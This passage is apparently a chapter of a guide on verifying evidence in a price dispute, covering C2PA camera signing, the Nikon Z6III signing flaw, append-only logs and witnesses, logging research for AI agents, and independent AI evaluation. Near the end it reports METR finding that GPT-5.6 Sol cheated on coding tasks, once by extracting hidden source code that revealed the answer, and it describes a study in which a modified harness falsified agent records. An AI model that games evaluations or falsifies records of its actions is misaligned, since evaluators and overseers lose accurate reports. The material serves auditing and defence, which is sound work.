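Early camera signing systems failed to store their keys securely. In 2010 and 2011 the Russian software company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted secret keys from Canon and Nikon cameras. It used them to make altered pictures that passed the manufacturers' verification software.

Google designed its Pixel 10 phones to prevent the theft of signing keys. According to Google's own account, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), the phone creates each signing key inside a separate security chip, the Titan M2, which strongly resists attempts to extract or alter the keys it holds. The phone sends the matching public key to Google's certificate authority, along with an **attestation**, which is signed evidence from the phone's hardware about the device and its software.

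The authority uses the attestation to check several things before it issues a certificate:

- The request comes from a genuine phone, and the security chip created the key.
- The phone started up securely with a certified version of Android.
- The operating system and other core software have had security updates recently enough.
- The app asking for the certificate is a registered one, not an imitation.

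Most systems would ask the user to log in at this stage to prevent fraud. Google's authority doesn't, because a login would create a record connecting her to her certificates. It also has a policy of not logging internet addresses that could identify her.

When the observer presses the shutter, the camera app assembles the manifest and the chip signs it. Each key signs only one picture. If a phone signed every picture with the same key, anyone could link a picture the observer posted under her own name to one she leaked anonymously.

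The phone can also produce a timestamp without a connection. It keeps a second clock, which the user cannot reset, in a secure area, synchronises it while online and signs the time with each picture. The clock keeps running offline, but only while the phone stays switched on.

At launch, the Pixel's camera app attached these records to JPEG photographs. An observer who films the price board, or records a phone call with a sales agent, cannot assume that her device will sign the recording.

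### What an Assurance Level covers

C2PA calls the security levels in its conformance program Assurance Levels. A higher level indicates more confidence that the records a product signs reflect the product's intended behaviour, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Applicants must explain how their product creates and stores keys and resists misuse. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from a company that sells C2PA services, describes two levels, with stricter security controls for Level 2. The Pixel 10's camera app reached Level 2.

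A guarantee of "intended behaviour" is limited, because the manufacturer may have intended something unwise and because the behaviour depends on software that can change after approval. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any signed record is "fundamentally dependent on the integrity of the application and the OS", and that both need the latest security patches.

The phone's security chip signs whatever picture the camera app sends it and cannot check that picture against the real scene. An attacker who took control of the app could therefore get a genuine signature on a false picture without copying the key. Attestation, which checks the app and the phone's software when the phone requests a signing certificate, makes this harder by excluding imitation apps and phones with old software. But it cannot detect a takeover that happens after that check or that exploits an unknown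 flaw.

Young and colleagues are much less optimistic about ordinary devices, and they rule out high-confidence results from conventional offline cameras. On most computers, the owner can replace or alter any program, including the one that writes the manifest. The hardware may stop the owner from copying the signing key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from using the key.

The two accounts are compatible. Young and colleagues consider the problem fairly manageable on current phones, and cite Google's post as an example. Android and iOS can protect an app from other apps and even from the phone's owner, and can report whether anyone has modified it. Cameras vary more. Some expensive models have secure chips, but a cheap one may have no protected area.

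Young and colleagues have most confidence in signing on a company's servers, partly because they assume that the administrators want the service to work properly. A coalition investigating that company cannot assume this. The Pixel raises a similar problem in a dispute with Google, which designs the phone, its security chip and its operating system, and certifies the keys. In that dispute, the coalition should have at least one device from another manufacturer present, even if its Assurance Level is lower.

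### The Nikon Z6III signs pictures it did not take

Nikon released firmware for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. According to Nikon, photographers could request a certificate through its online service and load it onto the camera, which would then sign their pictures under the C2PA standard.

Within days, a user named Adam Horshack got the Z6III to sign a picture taken with another camera, without extracting the signing key or breaking the cryptography. One of the Z6III's shooting modes combines several exposures into a single image, and it accepted an exposure from a camera on which he had not enabled signing. The Z6III signed the combined image as if it had taken it, even though everything visible came from the other camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site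 accepted the result.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that he later had the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

The camera had a correct certificate, and a more secure chip would not have helped. PetaPixel suggested that the mode should reject unsigned pictures, or that the camera should not sign combined images at all. Either restriction would be simple to state, but it is difficult to find every function that needs one, because a modern camera can import, merge and convert pictures in many ways.

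Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it announced the **revocation**, or withdrawal, of every certificate it had issued, and told customers they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of origin. This included genuine pictures, because the signature alone could not distinguish them from false ones.

Even then, forgeries still passed verification. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, so a forger could keep signing by staying offline. Honest photographers who connected their cameras could no longer sign. The available checking tools also accepted pictures from cameras with revoked certificates, because they did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack turned that check on, his pictures failed it. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check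 automatic, a change Nikon could not make itself.

Software written since then can at least report the problem. The code in docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2*, a version of the open-source C2PA library, has separate results for a revoked certificate, an unrevoked certificate and an unreachable revocation service. A coalition should test its own checker on a file with a revoked certificate before relying on it. It should also treat a check as unfinished if the checker can't reach the service, because an attacker could otherwise hide a revocation by blocking the connection.

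Nikon's service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The camera has since received firmware 2.01, but What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists no changes to image signing.

According to the heise online commentary, the flaw probably led to few fake photographs, because few people use the system yet. It recommends that manufacturers test each other's firmware before release, even if this delays new products. The same idea would work inside a coalition, where rival members have good reason to look hard for flaws in each other's devices. A technician from the employers' association could spend a day trying to make the union's camera sign something false, and the union could do the same to the employers' phone.

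### Which pictures survive a stolen key

A stolen key causes a different problem from a firmware flaw, because pictures signed before the theft are still sound. The issuer wants to reject the thief's pictures without discarding the owner's. It can't rely on the date inside the file to do this, because anyone who has the key can sign any date. The date can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with it. Canon, which began rolling out a signing system for news organisations in May 2026, warns that its cameras take the time from an internal clock, which may not match the time of capture.

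An outside timestamp keeps a thief from backdating signatures made with a stolen key, because the thief cannot obtain a timestamp for a past date. C2PA's standard lets an issuer use these timestamps to limit a revocation to some of a key's signatures.

Suppose the union's observer uses a camera with a single long-term key. A thief copies the key on 10 March, the union discovers the theft on 20 March, and the issuer revokes the certificate, effective from 10 March.

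| Signed file | Outside timestamp | Result after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine picture from 4 March | 4 March | Survives |
| Genuine picture from 4 March | 12 March | Rejected, because the thief could have made it |
| Genuine picture from 4 March | None | Rejected for the same reason |
| Forgery from 15 March, dated 4 March | 15 March | Rejected |

The observer took all three genuine pictures on the same day with the same camera, but only the one she timestamped promptly can still serve as evidence. She timestamped another after eight days, which was too late.

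The issuer also has to decide when the theft happened, and often nobody knows. If the thief copied the key on 1 March, a forgery with a timestamp from 2 March will still pass verification if the revocation is dated 10 March. The safest choice is the last date on which someone can show that the key was secure, such as the day a technician inspected the camera. This protects the coalition from forgeries but also invalidates genuine pictures from the uncertain period. During a dispute, each member will be tempted to choose the date that saves their own evidence, so the members should agree on the rule beforehand.

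A timestamp cannot prove that a signed picture is genuine when the camera has a flaw like Nikon's. The Z6III could sign false pictures from the day the firmware came out, so there was no earlier period when the firmware's signatures were reliable. An early timestamp might make forgery less likely, because fewer people knew about the flaw then, but it could not rule it out.

Some certificates don't support revocation. According to C2PA, the certificate authority may then have to be removed from the trust list, which invalidates every manifest that depends on that authority. One stolen key could therefore discredit the work of thousands of unrelated photographers. Anyone choosing a signing device should ask whether its maker can revoke a single certificate and how soon verification software will detect the revocation.

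The Pixel's internal timestamps are useful when a certificate expires, but they are weaker evidence after a break-in because they come from the same phone as the picture. An attacker who controlled only the ordinary part of the phone could not change the secure clock, but one who had also broken into the secure area might be able to backdate a picture. The observer should therefore get an outside timestamp as soon as she has a signal again.

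### One certificate for each picture

Google uses each key only once, which limits the damage from some errors. If one certificate turns out to be invalid, the issuer can revoke it without affecting any other picture. Revoking the certificate of a camera with one long-term key could affect years of pictures.

But giving each picture its own certificate makes it harder to deal with a compromised phone. Suppose an attacker controls the employers' phone for a week and uses it to sign 50 false pictures. Nothing in the certificates shows that they belong together, and Lynch and Hanna say that neither Google nor anyone else could use the credentials to connect them. If so, Google cannot find and revoke all 50, even when the owner reports the attack. She can identify the pictures she took, but not the false ones she has never seen. Google could leave the false pictures' certificates valid or revoke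 a much larger group, including certificates for other people's genuine pictures.

There is no obvious way to revoke one phone's pictures without giving up some privacy, because someone has to know which certificates belong to the phone. The observer could keep a private list of the hashes of her genuine pictures and deposit a copy with a lawyer. After an attack, the coalition would accept only pictures on the list. The lawyer, rather than the public, would learn that the pictures came from the same phone, but this only works if she starts the list before the attack.

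The same privacy feature also makes it harder for groups that want several independent recordings to tell how many phones were used. Ten Pixel pictures with ten different certificates may have come from ten phones or from one. The coalition has to count the devices some other way, for instance by having observers from both sides write down who was holding which phone.

### Three devices, one maker or three

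Using several devices protects a coalition only to the extent that they fail separately. A device fails, in this sense, when an attacker can make it sign a false picture. Suppose, for illustration, that each device has a 5% chance of failing for reasons of its own, such as a careless owner, and that each maker has a 2% chance of a flaw that affects all its devices.

If three observers use the same maker's devices, all three fail when the maker has a flaw, or when it has none but each device fails alone:

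0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05³ = 0.0201, or about 2%

If they use three different makers, each device escapes failure with probability 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931, and fails with probability 0.069. The chance that all three fail is

0.069³ = 0.00033, or about 0.03%

Choosing different makers therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about 60. With three devices from one maker, almost all the risk comes from the shared flaw, so a fourth or fifth device from that maker would hardly reduce it.

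How much of this benefit the coalition receives depends on its rule for accepting evidence.

| | All three fail | At least two fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three devices from one maker | 2.0% | 2.7% | 16% |
| One device from each of three makers | 0.03% | 1.4% | 19% |

If the coalition requires all three pictures to agree, an attacker has to compromise every device to get a false price accepted, but only one to block the true price. With three makers, there is a 19% chance that at least one is vulnerable. If two matching pictures are enough, a single bad device can't block the finding, but the advantage of using different makers shrinks to a factor of about two. For a claim that could lead to a strike, the coalition might require all three to agree and treat a disagreement as a reason to look for invoices and witnesses. Two out of three may be enough for a routine complaint.

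Devices from different makers can still fail together. If all three makers relied on the same signing library or certificate authority, and that shared part had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all three devices fail would rise from 0.03% to about 1%, and most of the benefit of using different makers would be lost. The coalition should ask each maker who supplies its signing software and certificates.

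These figures are invented, and nobody has published reliable failure rates for signing devices. The calculation also leaves out the wholesaler, who can make the records from all three phones misleading at once by changing the board.

### A procedure for observers

The observers need some preparation, because several of these protections are impossible to add later.

1. A week before the visit, the groups choose devices from different makers, install the latest updates and let each other's technicians try to fool them. They record each device's model, software version, certificate authority and holder.

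2. They sign a test picture on each device and run it through the checking software. They also give the software a file with a revoked certificate and make sure that it fails.

3. On the morning of the visit, someone trusted by both sides draws a random code and sends it to the observers, who write it on a card and include it in their pictures. A picture showing the code cannot be older than the draw, unless someone added the code afterwards.

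4. At the wholesaler's, observers from rival groups photograph the board from different positions, with some wide shots that show the surroundings. They also ask for a dated written quote. A camera cannot tell them whether the wholesaler will really sell at £80.

5. They leave their phones switched on. At the first opportunity, they obtain an outside timestamp for each original file and send its hash to the other groups. They do the same for video and audio that their devices did not sign. This does not prove where a recording came from, but it will expose any later change.

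6. They keep the original files untouched and crop or brighten only copies. At least two rival groups store the originals with their certificates, timestamps and the results of the revocation check. If a source could be in danger, a lawyer or another agreed person holds the originals instead, and the groups receive only the hashes.

7. If anyone suspects a stolen key or a firmware flaw, the holder stops signing with that device and tells every group the same day. She keeps the device for examination and does not erase it. She also reports the problem to the manufacturer, since only the certificate's issuer can revoke it.

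8. After a key theft, the groups keep pictures whose outside timestamps are earlier than the last date on which the key was demonstrably secure. If the fault lies in the design of the product, they stop relying on all of its signatures, including those on pictures they believe to be genuine.

9. They then reconsider every finding that used the affected pictures. If the other devices, the written quote and the witnesses still support the £80 price, the finding stands without them. If not, the groups withdraw it until someone can check the price again.

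## Keeping logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Photographs of the price board can show what the item cost at the wholesaler, but not what the purchasing service quoted each buyer. The service's log, a list of its actions in time order, is the fullest record of those quotes. The operator keeps the log, and could change a £95 quote to £80 on the evening the union complains. In the early 1990s, cryptographers worked out how to expose such a change. Showing that the operator entered every quote is much harder.

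### From a chain to a tree

Suppose the log for the morning of 3 March has four entries.

| Entry | Time | Buyer | Quote | Hash of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Union | £95 | H1 |
| 2 | 09:05 | Employers | £80 | H2 |
| 3 | 09:10 | Church | £80 | H3 |
| 4 | 09:15 | Political party | £95 | H4 |

The simplest protection is a **hash chain**, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If the operator changes entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 2. Updating entry 2 to match changes its hash too, so the operator has to rewrite every later entry. Because changing any entry also changes the last hash, an outsider who saved that hash can detect the change.

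A hash chain protects much less if nobody outside has saved a hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 entries. The chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the final entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. An operator can also recalculate every hash after a change, which makes the whole chain look valid.

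Chains are slow to check, too. To confirm that entry 1 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the union would have to work through all the later ones. A **Merkle tree** avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. Writing hash(A, B) for the hash of two values joined together, the four entries give:

- H12 = hash(H1, H2)
- H34 = hash(H3, H4)
- Root = hash(H12, H34)

The root is a single value that depends on every entry. Suppose the operator has published it, and the union wants to know whether the log contains its £95 quote. The operator sends the union two values, H2 and H34, which together form an **inclusion proof**. The union then does three things:

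1. It computes H1 from its own saved copy of the quote.
2. It combines H1 with H2 to get H12.
3. It combines H12 with H34 and compares the result with the published root.

If the two roots match, the log contains the quote exactly as the union received it. If the operator had entered £80 instead, the union's calculation would give a different root, and nobody could feasibly find false values of H2 and H34 that would make the roots match.

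A **consistency proof** shows that the log has only grown. At 09:05 the log had two entries, and the union saved its root, H12. At 09:15 the operator publishes the root of all four entries and sends the union H34. The union combines its saved H12 with H34. If the result matches the new root, the union knows that the first two entries are unchanged, without having to see entries 3 and 4.

Inclusion proofs stay short because each one needs only one more hash when the log doubles in size. A proof takes two hashes in a log of four entries and three in a log of eight. Twenty doublings take a log from one entry to 1,048,576, so a proof for one entry among a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries, which matches this arithmetic.

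Together, the two proofs make an **append-only log** practical. Its keeper can add entries but cannot change or remove one undetected, as long as somebody else holds an earlier root.

### Certificate Transparency and the address 1.1.1.1

Website security already depends on logs like these. Browsers use certificates to recognise sites, so an attacker who obtains a false certificate may be able to impersonate a site without its owner finding out.

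Certificate Transparency makes website certificates public. Certificate authorities submit them to append-only logs, which return a signed timestamp as a receipt. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets anyone who has seen that receipt later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log cannot provide it, the receipt is evidence against the log's operator. Zhang writes that the system now protects billions of certificates.

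Such logs helped to expose a serious error in September 2025. An authority called Fina had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address where the network company Cloudflare runs a public service that translates website names into addresses. Youfu Zhang's public report of 3 September identified several of these certificates, three of them still valid that day. The next day, Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) listed twelve, all issued without the company's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare had no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

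The case also shows that a public log helps only if somebody reads it. CyberInsider notes that the twelve certificates came to light months after Fina issued them, when the earliest was about a year and a half old. Cloudflare heard about them through its own programme for reporting security flaws and a mailing list on Certificate Transparency. Each group in a coalition should therefore name someone to check the log regularly for entries in the group's name that it does not recognise, such as an order it never placed.

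The coalition could also keep a log of its own members' public keys. The IETF's *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft standard for such logs, uses the same inclusion and consistency proofs. If an impostor registered a second key for the employers, the employers could then find the entry in the log.

### One log in two versions

An operator could keep two logs and show each to a different group, which is called a **split view**. In the log it shows the union, every buyer paid £95, and in the one it shows the employers, every buyer paid £80. Each group finds its own quote in the log it sees, and each log only grows, so both pass every check described so far.

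The two versions have different roots, however. Laurie, one of the engineers behind Certificate Transparency, explains in a draft of the standard that people can detect the trick efficiently by comparing roots and consistency proofs. The comparison is necessary. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created forked logs at ten positions, checking one log at a time detected none of the forks, while comparing the logs with roots published elsewhere detected all ten.

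Coalition members can rely on a **witness** to compare roots routinely, so that nobody has to remember to read theirs to the others over the phone. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after a consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the log since then. Readers ignore any root without enough witness signatures. A witness sees only hashes, so the employers can run one without reading the union's quotes.

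The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses must be dishonest for a split view to succeed. Suppose each of the five groups runs a witness, and readers accept a root with three signatures. Two conflicting roots need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must sign both. An honest witness would refuse, but one dishonest witness is enough. If readers require four signatures, the two roots need eight, so at least three witnesses must sign both. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, a split view needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses.

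| Signatures required out of five | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Absent witnesses that stop the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring four out of five witnesses looks reasonable, because it protects readers even if the operator has won over two groups, and one broken computer does not delay everyone. This holds only if the witnesses really are separate. If all five groups rent the same witness service, they count as one witness.

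Groups that cannot agree on witnesses can instead publish the roots on a public blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one root for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 for 100,000 entries on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. If the service makes one entry a second, the operator could still rewrite the last 100 seconds of entries before each root is published. The blockchain stores only the roots, so somebody else has to preserve the entries.

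### What the operator never entered

Suppose the log contains 1,000 quotes for the item in March, all at £80. Its hashes are correct, entries have only been added, and all five witnesses have signed its root. If the service also quoted the union £95 and the operator never entered that quote, the log would be identical, so nobody could detect the omission by examining the log alone.

Zhao (2026) turns this argument into a proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, separating integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (every relevant event has an entry). Hashes, signatures and witnesses protect integrity. Zhao shows that if the party under investigation can leave out an action without changing anybody else's records, no sound rule can establish from those records that all its actions complied with a policy.

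Zhao's remedy starts with the wording of the claim. Before anyone opens the records, the parties should agree on the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. "Our service treats buyers fairly" is too vague for this, but "Every buyer who asked for this item on 3 March received the same price" is a start. The records may then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided.

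Contradicting the claim is easier than proving it. The union and the employers can contradict it with two signed quotes from 3 March, one for £95 and one for £80, even if every other entry is missing. The operator can prove its innocence only with evidence that covers every quote. This difference helps a coalition that suspects deception, and it also gives an honest operator a reason to want a complete record.

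In a teaching example Zhao invented, an AI agent sends emails for a company and keeps a signed log of them. The log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway, which other staff run, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual route, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the same account. The example shows why checking whether a log is complete requires a second record of the same events, kept by someone the first log's writer does not control.

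### None of 28 and all 28

Zhao supports this with one experimental result from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint Zhao cites under an earlier title. A harness is the software that connects an AI model to its tools and records what happens. The researchers modified one coding harness so that it wrote false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness also kept a hash chain over its own record.

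The chain verified on all 28 runs, as it should have, because the harness had written the false version before sealing it. The researchers had also kept a log outside the harness of every request to the model and every reply. Comparing each log against the other exposed all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications.

Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test because they knew beforehand what was false. They then carefully altered records from other runs. In one set, for which they had fixed all the comparison rules before the runs, the outside log exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another set, covering five record formats, it exposed 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules named in advance also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Further exemptions reduced these false alarms to one, though the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after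 reading the records.

Careful reading was a poor substitute. Twenty volunteers read altered and unaltered records from another set of runs, with three volunteers assigned to each record. By majority vote, they correctly identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly judged 10% of the unaltered ones to be altered.

Logs can also leave things out by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model's reply contained several, SWE-agent rejected it and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one other reason, it left replies out of the record on 19 of 28 runs in one set. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The same doubt applies to any transcripts that a developer gives investigators, including those from the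 July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

These results come from short coding tasks, and the researchers ran both the harness and the outside log. In a dispute, the operator might do the same, and could then falsify both. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 calls, which all matched the outside log exactly. This check works when one company runs the service and another supplies the model. If the coalition suspects a company that does both, it needs a second set of records kept elsewhere, such as in the buyers' email systems or by the firm that processes their payments.

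### Receipts and random checks

Buyers are the most obvious choice to keep a second record, since they receive every quote. A receipt lets them use their saved copies as evidence against the operator. With each quote, the service sends a receipt containing the hash of the log entry and a signed promise to add the entry to the log by a stated time. The buyer's software checks that the hash matches the quote on the screen, then stores the quote and the receipt. Later, the buyer demands an inclusion proof, which shows that the entry is in the log. If no proof arrives by the deadline, the buyer still has the operator's signed promise as evidence of what it failed to do.

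Buyers can detect dropped entries without checking every receipt. Suppose the operator has dropped 100 entries and the buyers check a random 2% of their receipts. Each dropped entry has a 0.98 chance of going unchecked, so the chance that all 100 go unchecked is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The buyers therefore have about an 87% chance of noticing at least one.

| Entries dropped | 2% of receipts checked | 5% checked | 10% checked |
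|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Checking 2% of a log of a million entries takes only 20,000 proofs of 640 bytes each, or about 13 megabytes. Random checks reveal habitual omission but are likely to miss a single omitted quote, so the union should always check the receipts it intends to rely on.

The calculation assumes that the checks are spread over all the buyers. If the missing entries all concern the church and the church never checks anything, the chance of noticing is zero. Each of the five groups should therefore check a share of its own receipts, without revealing in advance which ones.

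It also assumes that the buyers received receipts. Certificate Transparency enforces this through several major browsers, which refuse website certificates that arrive without proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to its holder. Buyers could do something similar by writing into their contracts that they will not pay any invoice without a valid receipt for the quote. The operator would then lose money on every entry it left out. Such a rule can't cover actions that involve nobody outside the company, such as a decision inside the service to classify the union as a customer who will pay more.

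Even an honest operator can break its promise to keep an entry if its computer crashes after sending the receipt but before saving the entry. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a logging program whose receipts show whether the record had already reached permanent storage. Waiting for storage slowed the program from about 27,000 records a second to about 240. That is still more than 20 million a day, which is enough for a purchasing service. The coalition should insist that the service wait for storage before sending each receipt, because otherwise the operator can blame every missing entry on a crash.

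### Logs for AI agents in 2026

Researchers proposed several logging systems for AI agents in 2026, all built from these same parts. Zhang's PunkGo is a small program on the user's own computer that records each action an agent submits to it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) packages a whole agent session into one sealed file, with a timestamp and enough detail to replay parts of it. Each system adds different features, and the developers have done fairly little testing.

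| Design | What its developers tested | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Artificial logs of up to 10,000 actions; speed also on five real coding sessions with 38 actions in total | Completeness, which the developers say is not a goal |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | One computer applying one simple text-matching policy | Records dropped before sealing; split views without an outside witness |
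| PunkGo (Zhang) | Five to 20 actions in most security tests; proofs for up to 10,000 entries | A computer's owner who rewrites the stored log |
| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | Ten scenarios and three kinds of tampering, all of which it rejected | False records signed by whoever holds the key; a check by an independent verifier |
| Outside log (Dai and colleagues) | Five harnesses on 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each | An operator who controls the outside log |

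Completeness is also the weak point of these logs. NovaFabric captured every model and tool call its developer expected, but only about 65% of the types of evidence each scenario was supposed to produce, because it does not yet record some kinds of event. In a test of 20 actions, PunkGo recorded all 15 that were permitted and refused the other five, which were outside the agent's permissions. By design, it does not log refused actions, so an investigator could not use the log to find out whether an agent had tried to exceed its permissions.

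None of these tests involved a real dispute between parties with something to lose. The hashing and signing are standard and give little cause for concern. A coalition choosing among such systems should ask which events the log records, who holds the signing key and who outside the company keeps the roots.

### Privacy, retention and access

A complete record of what a service told its customers also shows what the customers asked. The union's log entries might reveal that it is stocking up for a strike. The Agent Flight Recorder therefore logs only hashes and basic details, such as the time and the tool involved. It encrypts the full text and stores it separately, with a different key for each entry. An investigator looking into three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot read the rest. This protection depends on the operator choosing which keys to hand over. If a court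 orders the operator to surrender the key for a whole batch, every entry in that batch becomes readable.

Hashes do not hide short, predictable facts, as Beshane points out. The union's inclusion proof contains H2, the hash of the employers' entry. If that entry consists of a time, a buyer and a price, the union can hash the entry with each plausible price until one matches, and learn what the employers paid. The service can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry and telling only the buyer that number.

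A second writer creates another copy of the same sensitive material. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields needed to decide the agreed claim, with limits on access and on how long it keeps them. For a price dispute, these would be the item, the time, the buyer's code and the price. The second writer can leave out the buyer's conversation with the sales agent.

An append-only log is also hard to reconcile with a customer's right to have personal data deleted. The usual compromise is to destroy the decryption key, which leaves a hash in the log but makes the text unreadable. In the Agent Flight Recorder, this means destroying or replacing the key for the whole batch, since anyone who has it can work out the keys for individual entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European data protection law. They say that depends on the country, the retention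 policy and whether the remaining details still identify someone. NovaFabric can remove secrets such as passwords from a record and attach a signed statement saying so. After repairs to its rules, it removed all 14 types of planted secret and left nine harmless lookalikes in place.

Logs can also be deleted too early to settle a dispute. Zhang cites a minimum retention period of six months for the logs of high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. According to Zhao, the Act's logging duties begin on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. These duties do not specify which records would settle a particular claim, and a service that quotes prices may not count as high-risk. If the union disputes its March quote in November, a log kept for only six months will no longer contain the entry. The contract should require the operator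 to keep entries for as long as a buyer can bring a claim, and to stop deleting once a dispute begins. Buyers should also keep their own quotes, receipts and inclusion proofs, because an entry that everybody has lost cannot be recovered from a root.

The groups can divide access according to what each reader needs. The public can see the roots and the witnesses' signatures. A buyer can see its own entries, and a witness needs only the roots and consistency proofs. Investigators whom both sides accept can open the disputed entries. If a relevant log has disappeared, Zhao would have them report a record-keeping failure and leave the original claim undecided. The entry may be missing because data was lost, rather than because someone broke a rule.

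The operator may also refuse to reveal how its pricing model works. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) addresses a similar case, in which a public agency scores grant applications with AI but wants to keep its scoring rules from applicants, who could otherwise tailor their applications to the model. The agency would run the model in a protected area of a chip. The chip would use attestation, as the Pixel phone does, to sign a record linking the application, the exact version of the model and rules, and the score. An appeal board could then confirm that the same model scored two applicants without seeing how it works.

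Bicakci has not reported a test of the design. If it worked for a purchasing service, the union could learn whether the same model had quoted £95 to it and £80 to the employers. The union still wouldn't know why, because the signed record shows which model produced a price, not whether that model treats unions differently. Somebody independent would have to test the model to find that out.

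## Getting independent evaluations of AI systems

To test whether the purchasing service charges unions more because they are unions, somebody has to change the buyer, keep everything else the same and compare the prices. That would be a small **independent evaluation**, a test or investigation of an AI system or its developer by people the developer does not control.

Rivals are likely to dispute such a test. If the union runs it alone and finds overcharging, the employers can say that the union chose purchases that would support its complaint. The two groups therefore need to agree on the method before either has a result to defend.

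### The question and the scoring rule

The groups could ask how often the version of the service on sale in April quotes a union a higher price than an employer for the same item at the same moment. A broader question, such as whether the service discriminates against unions, leaves too much to argue about. To answer the narrower question, the testers set up pairs of accounts that differ only in the kind of buyer, use both to request the same item at the same moment, and save the two quotes.

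They also need a rule for results that don't fit the plan. Suppose that in 200 pairs the union account gets a higher price 30 times, no quote 30 times, and the same or a lower price 140 times. Counting the missing quotes as equal treatment gives an overcharging rate of 15% (30/200). Leaving those pairs out gives 17.6% (30/170), and counting them as worse treatment gives 30% (60/200). If the groups have agreed to cancel their contracts at 20%, whether they cancel depends on how they treat the missing quotes. The groups should choose a rule before the test starts, because once both sides have seen the figures, each will argue for the rule that suits it.

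### Three ways to count cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

The evaluator METR had to make a similar choice in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

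GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it scored the cheating attempts.

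| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

The first rule estimates what the model achieves legitimately. The last rule gives something closer to what it achieves by any means, although finding a bug in a test may be much easier than doing the work. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

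Under the standard rule, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. A reader who saw only the 270-hour figure would have ranked the models very differently.

METR already had a standard rule, so nobody could accuse it of choosing one to get a particular number. It also published the other two results and said it considered none of the three robust. A coalition should do the same. It could also agree beforehand to call a result inconclusive if reasonable alternative rules would put it on the other side of the threshold for action.

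METR still had to say whether the model was dangerous. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures, which matters to a group that distrusts the company.

### What auditors can see at each AI Assurance Level

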